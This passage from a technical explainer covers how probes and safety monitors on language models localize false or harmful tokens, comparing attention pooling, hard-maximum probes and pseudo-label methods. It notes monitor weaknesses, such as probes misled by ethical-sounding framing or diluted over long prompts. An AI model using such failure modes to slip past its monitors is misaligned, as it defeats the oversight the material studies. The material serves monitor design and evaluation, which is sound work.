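Attention pooling separates the question of where to look from the question of what is there. A query vector q gives each token an attention score q·hᵢ, and a softmax over the response turns these scores into attention weights aᵢ. A value vector v gives each token a value vᵢ = v·hᵢ. The response logit is the weighted sum of the values plus a constant:

a₁v₁ + … + a_T v_T + b.

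McKenzie and colleagues use a probe of this form. Setting the query to zero gives mean pooling, and setting it to v/τ gives softmax pooling. Attention pooling can therefore represent anything the other two can, but it requires learning a second vector.

Ilse and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version for multiple instance learning in 2018. They objected that the mean and the maximum are fixed in advance and can't adapt to the data. Their attention score comes from a small network, u·tanh(Ahᵢ), where the matrix A and the vector u are learned. The function tanh is almost linear between −1 and 1, which could limit what the network learns, so they also tried a gated form:

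u·(tanh(Ahᵢ) ⊙ σ(Bhᵢ)).

Here B is another learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sigmoid produces gate values between 0 and 1, which scale the entries of the other vector. A gate value of 0.95 reduces an entry of 0.8 only to 0.76, while a gate value of 0.1 reduces it to 0.08.

Ilse and colleagues wanted the positive instances in a positive bag to get the highest weights, so that a doctor could see which parts of a tissue image had led to a diagnosis. They acknowledged that the weights are a proxy for instance scores.

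The extra vector has brought modest gains in detection with language model probes. McKenzie and colleagues trained six kinds of probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B to recognize high-stakes situations. They used synthetic conversations for training and outside datasets for testing. Attention, softmax at temperature 5 and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data (above 0.95), but softmax did slightly better on the test data. Mean pooling did best when there were few training examples.

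McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these three did best because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. Max pooling came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may determine the stakes. This ranking may not carry over to detecting a single wrong date in a long answer, because the error is in only a few tokens.

An attention probe can also run while the model is writing. He et al. list it among the methods that need the complete exchange, but Kramár et al. give an algorithm that takes little compute to update the score at each new token. In principle, one can keep two running totals, Σexp(q·hᵢ)vᵢ and Σexp(q·hᵢ), and divide the first by the second. However, a probe trained only on finished responses has not been trained to score partial ones.

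### Weight, value and contribution

Anyone who wants to highlight tokens with an attention probe has to choose which of its numbers to show. Suppose such a probe, with b = 0, produces the following for the bridge answer:

| Token | It | opened | in | 1936 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Value | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution (weight × value) | −0.05 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

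The contributions add up to a response logit of 0.35, so the probe correctly classifies the answer as false. But "opened" has the highest weight, the full stop has the highest value, and "1936" makes the largest contribution. A heatmap of the weights would highlight "opened", a harmless verb whose value counts against classifying the answer as false.

McKenzie and colleagues show this in a trained probe. In a request about laundering money, "money" and "launder" had high values and high attention scores, and the probe rated the request as high-stakes. In another request, "jammer" had a high value, but the highest attention scores fell on "research" and "purposes", which had low values. Those two words drove the probe's low-stakes rating, although "jammer" could still be identified as suspicious from its value.

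A high weight on a token with a low value can help detection, because reassuring words are also evidence. But it can also cause errors. The same probe failed on phrases such as "responsible money laundering", in which ethical language accompanies an unethical aim. Its scores could also fall when a high-stakes request followed an ordinary one, such as a request for a holiday itinerary.

The attention weight may also fall on punctuation. The hidden states of full stops and commas often summarize earlier text, so a query that favors them can detect false sentences very effectively. The weights then show where the evidence is easy to read, which may be several tokens after the wrong word.

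Contributions combine weights and values, but they depend on an arbitrary zero point for the values. Because the weights sum to one, adding 10 to every value and subtracting 10 from b leaves the response logit unchanged. In the example, the contribution of "opened" would then be 0.50 × 9 = 4.5 and that of "1936" would be 0.35 × 12 = 4.2, so the verb would have the largest contribution. A linear probe can produce such a shift if the hidden states have a component that is nearly the same for every token. Two probes could then have the same weights and response scores but assign the largest contribution to different tokens.

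Measuring each value against the weighted average V = a₁v₁ + … + a_T v_T removes the problem, because aᵢ(vᵢ − V) does not change when all the values shift together. In the example, this quantity is −0.68 for "opened", 0.58 for "1936" and 0.18 for the full stop. It is also the derivative of the response logit with respect to token i's attention score, so its sign shows whether more attention to that token would raise or lower the logit. It explains only the probe's decision, and a comparison with marked spans is needed to check whether that decision rests on the offending words.

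Softmax pooling avoids much of this ambiguity because its weights rise with its values, so maps of the two rank the tokens in the same order. Mean pooling has only the values to map. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes last-token, mean and attention pooling, and draws its token heatmaps from mean pooling. For attention probes, it averages the scores of three training runs, which could agree on the response score while attending to different tokens.

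### False alarms that attention can hide

An attention probe can reduce its loss on a true response either by lowering a token's high value or by moving attention away from that token, so training on true responses may leave the high value in place. The five tokens of the true answer from earlier scored 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1. With equal weights, the response logit is −0.4. If the first token's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.04 and the other tokens share the difference, the logit drops to −0.88, although the first token's value is still 2.

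*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* predicted such false alarms from the gradients. In a negative recording, the gradients shift attention towards the frames with the lowest probabilities, so other frames can keep high probabilities. In one recording of speech and bicycle noise, the attention network correctly predicted that there was no bus. Its attention went mostly to a moment about eight seconds in, when the bus probability was low, but it gave high bus probabilities to frames between about four and six seconds. The paper reports that such false positives were common throughout the data.

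Attention pooling therefore discards some information in a negative label that copied labels and max pooling both use. This matters most when someone trains an attention probe on whole responses and then displays its values as token scores.

### Long inputs and the hard maximum

Attention weights become diluted in longer prompts, just as softmax weights do. Suppose the query gives one important token an attention score 8 higher than each of the others. That token's weight is 0.97 in a prompt of 100 tokens, 0.75 in one of 1,000, and 0.003 in one of a million. Training on short prompts does little to increase the score gap because the token already receives nearly all the weight.

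Kramár and colleagues encountered dilution on this scale in their cyberattack probes for Gemini. Their attention probe passes each hidden state through a small neural network and then uses several *heads*, each with its own query and value vector, whose outputs it adds up. The harmless prompts in their long-input test averaged over 900,000 tokens. One remedy, *MultiMax*, drops the attention weights and takes the highest value for each head. Another computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. The results on long prompts were:

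| Probe | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, trained without long prompts | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained with long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in training, hard maximum in testing | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Hard maximum in training and testing | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest attention-weighted window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

In Kramár and colleagues' figures, the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, although they write that it overtriggers on long inputs.

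Replacing the attention weights with a hard maximum fixed the misses but flagged 44% of harmless prompts. This would be expected if the attention weights had been suppressing false alarms. A token with a high value and almost no weight has little effect on an attention probe's output, but it can determine the output under a hard maximum, and a prompt of a million tokens is more likely to contain such a token. Training with the hard maximum penalizes these tokens directly, and it reduced the false alarms to under 8%. Other differences between the probes may also have contributed, since Kramár and colleagues selected each probe from 100 training runs and some of the hard-maximum designs varied greatly between runs.

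The windowed probe had a better balance than either hard-maximum design. Attention weights can't dilute the evidence much within ten tokens, and the rest of the prompt affects the result only through the scores of other windows. The highest-scoring window also shows roughly where the evidence is, though no finer than ten tokens. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments.

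Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times more expensive, because the hidden states no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. Attention probes also did very well on public datasets whose training and test data came from the same distribution. The weakness is therefore specific to probes used on much longer texts than they were trained on. Most model responses are far shorter than these prompts, but training a probe on one-sentence answers and applying it to long reports would be a milder version of the same change.

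### When attention loses to the mean

Attention pooling can reproduce mean pooling exactly by setting its query to zero, so when it does worse, the cause must be in the training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a case where it did worse. To make probes transferable between language models, the paper replaces each hidden state with its angular distances to a fixed set of 600 example prompts, called anchors. The probes predict whether a separate safety model would label a response as unsafe.

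With these features, a single-head attention probe consistently had a much lower AUROC than a linear probe with mean pooling. This held on both datasets, whether the probe was tested on the model it was trained on or on a different one. Unsafe responses were rare, making up 2.0% to 12.2% of responses on one dataset and 8.7% to 11.3% on the other across the six models in the main comparison. Only 600 prompts were available for training, so at a rate of 2% the probe would have about 12 unsafe responses from which to learn both which features indicate harm and which tokens to weight most.

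Giving the rare class more weight in the loss helped the attention probe substantially but had no overall effect on mean pooling. Bakker and Louizos take this as a sign that the query gets too little training signal when unsafe examples are scarce. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling did best with small training sets, which fits the same explanation.

However, class imbalance can't fully explain the failure. Even after balancing, attention still performed worse overall, and stronger regularization closed little of the gap. The remaining gap was largest for long responses on one dataset and for medium-length responses on the other. When ordinary hidden states were used instead of the anchor distances, attention performed similarly to mean pooling, although the labels were just as skewed. The failure is therefore specific to using attention with these particular features, and Bakker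 and Louizos don't identify its cause.

### Forcing attention to be selective

An ordinary attention probe's loss does not require its weights to concentrate on a few tokens. Li and Zhan add two loss terms that encourage this concentration in OutGuard, their safety monitor for models that take images as well as text. OutGuard averages the hidden states of a response using the gated attention of Ilse and colleagues, then classifies the average with a linear layer.

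One term added to the loss is the entropy of the weights, −Σaᵢ log aᵢ, because minimizing it makes the weights sparse. The entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when all the weights are equal, at 1.61 for five tokens and 5.70 for 300. The weights in the table above have an entropy of 1.16.

The other is a contrastive loss, which works within one response. It selects the tokens with the highest attention weights as key tokens, and the best setting took a share of 0.3. It then rewards the classifier for representing each key token as similar to another key token and different from the tokens with low weights. If s⁺ is the similarity to the other key token and the sⱼ are the similarities to the low-weight tokens, the loss for that token is

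−log[exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)].

If τ = 0.5 and a key token has a similarity of 0.8 to the other key token and 0.2 to each of two low-weight tokens, the loss is −0.51. If all three similarities were 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. The loss can be negative because the sum in the denominator leaves out the other key token.

On the main test, OutGuard detected harmful responses with an AUROC of 0.973 on LLaVA 1.6 and 0.994 on Qwen 3.5. On datasets it had not been trained on, it scored 0.943 and 0.939. The closest competitor, an earlier detector that Li and Zhan retrained on the same data, scored 0.947 and 0.903 on the main test and 0.831 and 0.689 on the new datasets.

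The ablation's apparently large effects are hard to interpret. OutGuard trains a classifier for every layer of the language model and keeps those that score above 0.9 on a validation measure. Without the gate, the entropy term or the contrastive term, no classifier passed, leaving no detector, so Li and Zhan assigned the system the worst possible result. Classifiers that narrowly missed the cut-off would have produced the same result as classifiers that had learned nothing. The final decision is also a majority vote across layers. For LLaVA, 18 layers vote, each with its own attention weights, which may highlight different tokens.

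Neither added term uses the response label, which is a problem for localization. Both terms also apply to harmless responses, where they concentrate attention on a few tokens even though none is harmful. In a harmful response, the contrastive term trains the classifier to separate the tokens with the highest attention weights from the rest. This sharpens the distinction if the highest weights are on the harmful instructions, but if they are on an opening such as "Sure, here are the steps", it separates those words from the instructions that make the response harmful.

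## Pseudo-labels: inferring token labels before training on them

Most of the methods so far combine the tokens into one response score and compare it with the response's label. A pseudo-label method instead infers a label for every token, then trains the probe on those labels as if an annotator had supplied them. This training is ordinary supervised learning, so the result depends on the quality of the inferred labels.

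A response label contains far less information than the labels of its tokens. Suppose that each of five tokens is independently positive with probability one half. The five token labels then carry 5 bits of information, but the response label carries only 0.2 bits because it is positive 31 times out of 32. Ma and colleagues prove that a bag's label always carries less information than the labels of its instances if the instances are independent and identically distributed. The missing information can come from patterns across many responses, an assumption about proportions, another model, or internal features whose meaning is already known.

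### The relabeling loop

The classic method is mi-SVM, which Andrews and colleagues introduced in 2002. It uses a support vector machine, but the same loop works for any probe:

1. Label every token 1 in positive responses and 0 in negative responses.
2. Train the probe on these labels.
3. Score the tokens of the positive responses again. Label a token 1 if its logit is above 0, and 0 otherwise.
4. If a positive response now has no positive token, label its highest-scoring token 1.
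5. Repeat from step 2 until no label changes.

Tokens in negative responses keep the label 0 throughout. The first pass is plain label copying, and the later passes correct it.

Suppose that the first pass gives "It opened in 1936." its usual logits. One round of relabeling then produces:

| Token | It | opened | in | 1936 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Copied label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
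| New label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the token's loss with the new label | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.12 | −0.27 |

The year gets a positive label, which is correct if the probe is meant to mark wrong content. But the full stop also gets one, because its logit of 1 is above the threshold of 0. Its slope is more than twice as steep as the year's, so the next training step raises the full stop's logit more than the year's. A threshold of 1.5 would have selected only the year, but the response label provides no basis for choosing 1.5 over 0.

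Step 4 keeps the classifier from labeling every instance negative. Ma and colleagues point out that a classifier that relabels instances without constraints tends to do this, because the only instance labels known for certain are negative. Their method imposes constraints derived from the positive bag labels, one of which also forces the classifier to learn the hard positive instances. Step 4 is a much weaker constraint. If all five logits in the bridge answer were 3 lower, none would pass the threshold, and step 4 would label only "1936" positive.

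Errors that the probe misses are a bigger problem here than under max pooling. Suppose the invented citation in the false biography has a logit of 6 and the wrong date has a logit of −1. Max pooling would leave the date's score alone, but the loop labels the date 0 and trains the probe to treat it as correct. The loop's advantage is that it can train on several offending tokens at once.

### Labels from the probe itself

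sAwMIL, the method of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, relabels only once. It adapts sbMIL, an algorithm that Bunescu and Mooney published in 2007 for bags with few positive instances. Each of its three probes (for true, false and "neither") goes through the same three stages.

The first stage trains a support vector machine on a mixture of tokens and bags. Every token in a negative bag should have a logit of −1 or lower. A positive bag of T tokens should have a mean logit of at least

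(2 − T)/T,

which is the mean of one token at +1 and T − 1 tokens at −1. The target is −0.6 for five tokens, so the bridge answer, with its mean of 0, already meets it. Violations add a penalty to the loss. The optimization problem is convex, so the solution doesn't depend on an initial guess as it does in the loop. But for 300 tokens the target is −0.993, which is hardly different from the −1 required of a negative token. Long positive bags therefore put little pressure on the probe.

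To assign the pseudo-labels, the second stage pools the tokens from all positive bags and selects the top-scoring fraction η, a guess at the witness rate. It labels a selected token positive only if the token also belongs to the part of the statement that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." It labels all other tokens negative. Because all the bags share one cut-off, one statement may get several positive tokens and another none.

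In the third stage, an ordinary support vector machine trains on the relabeled tokens and ignores which bag they came from.

The position rule is the only change from sbMIL, and it requires knowing where each claim is completed, which a response label doesn't show. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad know this because they built their statements from templates. For a chatbot's answer, another method would have to locate that point first. The rule may not exclude the full stop, since some of the paper's examples give the completing part as "Latvia."

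The results below are Matthews correlation coefficients, for which 1 is perfect and 0 is random, averaged over the 16 language models:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word meanings | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

sAwMIL beat a similar three-class classifier trained on the last token in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. However, only sAwMIL could abstain, using a calibration method called conformal prediction. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad counted only the statements on which it gave a verdict, its average on unfamiliar topics rose from 0.63 to 0.82 after training on cities, from 0.76 to 0.88 after medicines, and from 0.81 to 0.86 after word meanings. Skipping difficult statements may therefore explain some of its lead.

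Another experiment tested whether the language models use the direction that sAwMIL found for "true". Shifting the hidden state along this direction just before the answer affected the probability of the correct ending differently from that of random words. The standardized effect was 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the best rival probe and 0.16 for the weakest.

The evidence on single tokens consists of example plots, in which the sAwMIL probes mark only the words that complete a claim, while the last-token classifier also marks words such as "this" and "is". Some of that precision comes from the position rule, which labeled every earlier token negative during training. A positive pseudo-label in sAwMIL means that a token scored high and was in a position the rule allows. If the first stage relies on a shortcut that appears in those positions, the final probe will learn it too.

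### Proportions and prior scores

In a related problem called learning from label proportions, the bag's label gives the share of its instances that are positive. If a grader reported that a fifth of the bridge answer was wrong, the token probabilities should average 0.2. They currently average 0.5, so training would lower them. A proportion limits how many tokens can be positive but doesn't determine which ones.

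*FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption for one of its six datasets, QA-Feedback, whose labels record only which of two responses people preferred. It averages the sentence scores in each response to get s₁ and s₂, then takes s₂/(s₁ + s₂) as the probability that people prefer response 2. For the other datasets, it uses the minimum or maximum sentence score, in line with the standard assumption. Its instances are sentences, and its classifier is a small network that takes embeddings from a separate text encoder as input.

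Most of the extra information comes from rough guesses about the sentences, which FRACTAL calls priors. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms, with weights that add up to one:

- The bag loss is the cross-entropy between the response's label and the combined sentence predictions.
- The point-prior loss is the cross-entropy between each sentence's prediction and a guess at its label. The usual guess is (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the sentence and of the question or source text.
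- The pair-prior loss compares two sentences with predictions a and b. If p is the guessed probability that they have the same label, the loss is |p − ab| · |p − (1 − a)(1 − b)|. The guess comes from the correlation between their embeddings.

The pair-prior loss mainly pushes similar sentences towards the same label, and favors agreement much more strongly than disagreement. When p is 1, the loss for two confident predictions is 0 if they agree and 1 if they disagree. When p is 0, the sentences should have different labels, but the loss is 0 either way. This is unhelpful when a false sentence closely resembles the true ones around it.

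After this training, FRACTAL finds the most likely set of sentence labels that is consistent with the response's label, and trains a new classifier on it. For binary labels, this is the same as running steps 3 and 4 of the loop once. Suppose that the three sentences of a false response have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 of being false. The most likely labeling has no false sentences, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.38, but that contradicts the response's label. The most likely labeling that is consistent with it marks only the first sentence as false, with probability 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.25. FRACTAL skips this step for the QA-Feedback classifier because it can't be used with preference labels.

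Makhija and colleagues tested the sentence scores against human or synthetic sentence labels. The AUROCs were:

| Dataset and target | Best untrained prior | Trained on whole responses | Bag loss only | FRACTAL | Trained on sentence labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA, sentences with the answer | 0.631 | 0.582 | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| QA-Feedback, irrelevant sentences | 0.535 | 0.491 | 0.511 | 0.537 | 0.652 |
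| WikiCatSum, unsupported sentences | 0.639 | not given | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.831 |
| AquaMuSe, unsupported sentences | 0.793 | 0.695 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.878 |
| PRM800K, wrong reasoning steps | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.652 |

The sixth dataset, FiRA, has graded relevance scores, and FRACTAL's errors there were also slightly smaller than those of the bag loss alone.

FRACTAL beat the bag loss on every dataset, but on QA-Feedback and WikiCatSum it was hardly better than a prior that needed no training. The WikiCatSum prior came from an 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether one text supports another. Without priors, the bag loss did worse than chance on WikiCatSum. The pseudo-labels added little. They raised AUROC by 0.019 on MultiSpanQA, 0.005 on PRM800K and nothing on WikiCatSum, compared with the best classifier trained with priors but without pseudo-labels.

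FRACTAL's headline result is that it reaches up to 93% of the performance of training on sentence labels. That figure is a ratio of two AUROCs, and random guessing already scores an AUROC of 0.5. Counting only AUROC above 0.5, FRACTAL reaches 83% of the supervised classifier's performance on AquaMuSe, 61% on PRM800K and 24% on QA-Feedback.

The sentence scores gave mixed results as rewards for training language models. On PRM800K, the model trained with them solved 24.2% of problems, compared with 18.9% for a model rewarded only for whole solutions. On QA-Feedback, training with them slightly raised the overlap with reference answers, but Claude 3 Opus rated answers from the model rewarded only for whole answers as more relevant on 63% of questions.

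FRACTAL labels a sentence as bad partly because it differs from the question or source. This is suitable for finding irrelevant sentences. But if the source gives 1937 as the year a bridge opened, "It opened in 1936" will have nearly the same embedding as the correct sentence. The similarity prior would therefore count it as supported, and the pseudo-labels can contain the same mistake.

### Rollouts and a judge

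The safety monitor in Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gets its token labels from other language models. Qwen Team starts with responses labeled unsafe or "controversial" (harmful or not depending on context or policy). It then uses two checks to look for the first token in each one that makes the text unsafe.

In the first check, several language models continue the response from each token, and a guard model classifies each completed response. A token passes if at least 85% of these responses are unsafe or controversial. Qwen Team chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments.

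A forecast can be high before any harm has appeared, since some prompts lead to harmful answers no matter how the response begins. The second check therefore has a language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge whether the text so far is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next. The first token to pass both checks becomes the boundary. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and earlier tokens count as safe.

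The same procedure applies to the bridge answer, with falsehood in place of harm. If the models name a wrong year in six out of ten continuations, the forecast stays at 0.6 until the year appears and fails the first check. If they name a wrong year in nine, the token "It" passes the first check, but a judge would reject it because the text so far makes no claim. Either way, the boundary is "1936", and the full stop also becomes positive because it comes after the boundary.

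A positive token label here means that the response has become unsafe by that token, whether or not the token is part of the unsafe passage. If a 300-token response contains harmful instructions from token 50 to token 80, the procedure marks 251 tokens as positive, and 220 of them come after the instructions. These labels suit a monitor that stops the response at the first alarm, but a probe trained on them would highlight everything from the boundary to the end of the response.

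The labels can also pass on errors that the models share. The guard, the judge and the models that labeled the guard's training data all come from the Qwen family, so requiring both checks to agree won't remove a mistake common to the whole family. The continuations also come from the chosen models, so they may differ from what the original model would have written.

Qwen Team trained a token classifier on these labels, averaging the loss over all tokens of a response. The classifier raises an alarm when two tokens in a row are unsafe or controversial. In about 86% of 813 test responses, the first alarm fell within the sentence that annotators had marked as the start of the harm. Qwen Team used sentences because annotators often disagree about the exact token, and removed responses where they disagreed about the sentence. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the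 classifier detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such responses.

### Labels from interpretable features

Sparse autoencoder features, which Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, can supply token labels without another model reading the text. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such features to turn a guard that judges complete texts into one that works token by token. Its main method needs no training beyond choosing 32 features and summing their weighted activations. A variant, NExT-Guard*, trains on pseudo-labels.

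The variant first treats each feature as a classifier for whole responses, predicting "unsafe" if the feature is active on any token. It ranks the features by F1 and keeps the best three for labeling. A token gets the label 1 if at least one of the three is active on it and the response is unsafe. Every other token gets 0. Finally, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) learns to predict these labels from the 10,000 highest-ranked features.

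Suppose one of the three features is active on names of explosives. In an unsafe response that gives instructions for a bomb, the rule labels those names 1 but may miss the steps for using them. In a safe response about the history of mining, it labels the same names 0. The rule therefore amounts to label copying restricted to tokens where a labeling feature is active, and on those tokens the ideal classifier still predicts whether the response is unsafe.

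The restriction keeps most ordinary words from being labeled positive, but it also introduces errors. Three features can't cover every kind of harm. If a response explains how to commit fraud and none of the three is active, all of its tokens become negative training examples, because the rule has no equivalent of step 4 in the loop. The ranking also uses only response labels, so it can select a feature that activates on a typical opening of harmful answers instead of on the harm itself.

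NExT-Guard*, which was trained on the pseudo-labels, did slightly worse than the simpler training-free version, with an average F1 of 82.0 compared with 84.3 on three sets of model responses. Fang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may need to consider neighboring tokens as well. Both versions had higher averages than the best streaming monitor trained on token labels, which averaged 77.0, but the lead came from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard* scored 83.3 and that monitor scored 63.7. NExT-Guard* was slightly behind the monitor on the other two datasets.

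Fang and colleagues also had annotators mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. The training-free version tended to raise its alarm close to the first marked token, while Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming model often raised its alarm before it. This is compatible with the 86% that Qwen Team reports, because an alarm several words too early can still fall within the right sentence. The two tests also used different responses, and Fang and colleagues chose theirs because the unsafe passages were easy to locate.

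### Confirmation bias

When a probe trains on labels it produced, its mistakes can become training targets, a problem called confirmation bias. In the bridge answer, the first relabeling makes the full stop positive, training raises its score, and the next relabeling makes it positive again. If the other tokens also move towards their labels, the loop stops after one round because no label changes. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct.

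The training loss is no guide either. In the bridge answer, the average token loss is 0.91 with the copied labels and 0.31 with the new ones. The probe hasn't changed, so the loss fell only because the labels moved towards the probe's existing scores.

Pseudo-labels from another model avoid this feedback, but the probe can still learn that model's mistakes. Systematic errors do more damage than random ones, which mostly weaken the training signal. If a labeling model always marks the full stop after a false claim, more data will only make the probe better at finding those full stops.

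One guard is to use *soft labels*, which are probabilities instead of zeros and ones. If the tokens are treated as independent, and P is the probability that at least one of them is positive, the response label changes token i's probability from pᵢ to

qᵢ = pᵢ/P.

In the bridge answer, P is 0.99, so the full stop's soft label is 0.74, barely above its current probability of 0.73. The slope of its loss is −0.008, compared with −0.27 for the hard label, so an uncertain guess has much less influence. However, noisy-or pooling gives exactly the same slopes, since pᵢ − pᵢ/P = −pᵢ(1 − P)/P. These soft labels therefore fail on long responses, as noisy-or does.

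Another safeguard is *held-out relabeling*. The developer splits the data in half, trains a model on each half, and uses each model to relabel the other half, so that neither model can repeat labels it has memorized. Qwen Team did this when training its guard model, whose labels applied to whole prompts and responses. Relabeling with a larger model raised the guard model's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the type of text and on whether controversial content counted as unsafe. The method removes errors that occur in only one half of the data, but if full stops after false claims score high in both halves, both models will label them positive.

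A small set of marked spans can correct such shared errors because the marks come from outside the pseudo-labeling loop. If annotators mark the incorrect year but not the full stop in a few hundred answers, their marks provide direct evidence of which token should score high. The spans can also be used to choose the threshold for relabeling.

Makhija and colleagues tested a version of this by adding sentence labels for 20% of the training sentences. FRACTAL's AUROC rose from 0.537 to 0.585 on QA-Feedback, but by only 0.004 on MultiSpanQA and 0.006 on PRM800K. On WikiCatSum it rose from 0.643 to 0.662, while a classifier trained on the same sentence labels alone reached 0.773. The pseudo-labels made the result worse on WikiCatSum, so a developer who has marked spans should also train a probe on those spans alone and compare the two.

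### The cost of pseudo-labels and direct annotation

Relabeling with the probe itself takes very little compute once the hidden states are stored, since each round only trains another small classifier. The feature rule in NExT-Guard also takes little compute if a suitable autoencoder already exists. FRACTAL needs a sentence encoder and, for some priors, a large model that checks support, but it needs far fewer labels. On PRM800K, it used labels for 98,000 solutions instead of 663,000 steps.

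Rollouts take far more computation. Suppose a developer tests every position in a 300-token response with eight continuations each, the number Subhnil and colleagues typically used. If every continuation runs to the 300th token, the models generate about 359,000 tokens and the guard classifies 2,400 completed responses. If the harm begins at token 50, stopping at that boundary would reduce the number of generated tokens to about 110,000.

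Alternatively, a developer can ask a language model to mark the offending span directly. For harmful text, the model may need to read the response only once, because it can usually recognize dangerous instructions without outside evidence. This should then take much less compute than rollouts, and the model can also mark where the span ends. Rollouts make more sense when the developer wants a forecast or wants to know which step introduced the error in a line of reasoning.

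For factual errors, direct annotation takes more work because the annotating model has to look up each claim, as in the web-search pipeline of Obeso and colleagues. The labels are imperfect, but they apply to specific entities, so they mark an invented date and not the full stop after it. For a probe that has to show readers which words are wrong, a few hundred answers annotated this way may be more useful than many more rounds of relabeling, which add no new evidence about where the error is.

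## When response labels can determine token labels

When the training data has no marked error spans, a probe must learn where errors are from response labels alone. In some training sets, the labels are consistent with only one location for each error. In others, a probe can mark the wrong words and still fit the labels as well as one that marks the right words.

### What zero loss requires

With max pooling, a probe fits the response labels if it scores every token of every true response low and at least one token of every false response high. If low means a logit of −m or less and high means m or more, the cross-entropy loss on each response is at most log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.018 for m = 4 and 0.00005 for m = 10. Multiplying a linear probe's weights and constant by ten raises m from 1 to 10 without changing the order of any tokens, so scaling can bring the loss of any linear probe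 that fits the labels as close to zero as one likes. The loss therefore can't distinguish between these probes. Regularization can, because it favors the pattern that a small weight vector picks out most clearly, but that pattern may not be the error.

Suppose a false response has U tokens whose hidden states never occur in a true response. The hidden states of its other tokens do occur in true responses, so those tokens must be labeled as not offending. At least one of the U tokens must be offending, which leaves 2^U − 1 ways to label them. In the bridge answer, "It opened in 1936.", true answers that also begin "It opened in" leave U = 2, so the offending tokens could be the year, the full stop, or both. The response labels determine which token is offending only when U = 1.

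Hidden states rarely repeat across different prompts, so the probe also has to generalize between similar ones. A small training set doesn't force it to. A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers can fit any labels on 4,097 tokens, unless the states happen to be affinely dependent. A training set of 100 responses with 40 tokens each has only 4,000 tokens, so low scores in the true responses might not restrict the scores in the false ones.

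### A wrong year and "according to"

A training set might have both a wrong year and the phrase "according to" in every false response, and neither in any true response. For example, one false response is "According to the guide, it opened in 1936." and one true response is "It opened in 1937." Suppose one scorer gives wrong years a logit of 4, another gives "according" and "to" a logit of 4, and both give every other token −4.

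| Scorer | Highest logit, false response | Highest logit, true response | Loss on each | Localization AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks wrong years | 4 | −4 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Marks "according to" | 4 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.39 |

Both scorers detect false responses perfectly. The second scores two of the other nine tokens above the year and the remaining seven equal to it, so it localizes worse than chance. A better loss or more data of the same kind would not help, because the response labels would be the same if the graders had objected to the phrase instead of the year.

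Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, give the same example with cutlery. If spoons and forks only appear together in photographs, you can't tell from the photograph labels which of the two is the spoon.

Adding one true response, "According to the guide, it opened in 1937," breaks the tie. The scorer that marks "according to" has a loss of 4.02 on this response, while the scorer that marks wrong years still has a loss of 0.018.

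The position of the phrase matters, however. If a true and a false response to the same prompt both open with "According to the guide", the hidden states in that opening are identical, so no probe can score them high in one response and low in the other. If the false response is "It opened in 1936, according to the guide.", the phrase follows the wrong year, and its hidden states can contain evidence of the error. They differ from the hidden states in a true response that has 1937 in the same sentence. That true response rules out a probe that scores the phrase high regardless of the year, but a probe could still score the phrase's "to" high after a wrong year and low after a correct one.

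Cutting false responses short narrows the possibilities further. If a grader also rejects "It opened in 1936" without the full stop, at least one of those four tokens must score high. The true answers already require low scores for the first three, so the year must score high. This shows where the error begins, but the full stop could still score high in the complete response.

### Two errors in one response

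For the same reason, a probe can fail to learn a second error in the same response. In the earlier example, where false biographies contain both an invented citation and a wrong date, a probe can meet both requirements by marking only the citation or only the date.

Copied labels would train the probe to mark both errors, but also the full stop after the date. Max pooling allows any set of marked tokens that includes at least one from each false response, whereas copied labels train the probe to mark every state that occurs only in false responses. The span containing the error usually has more tokens than max pooling requires and fewer than copied labels would mark.

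### How often ordinary tokens must appear in true responses

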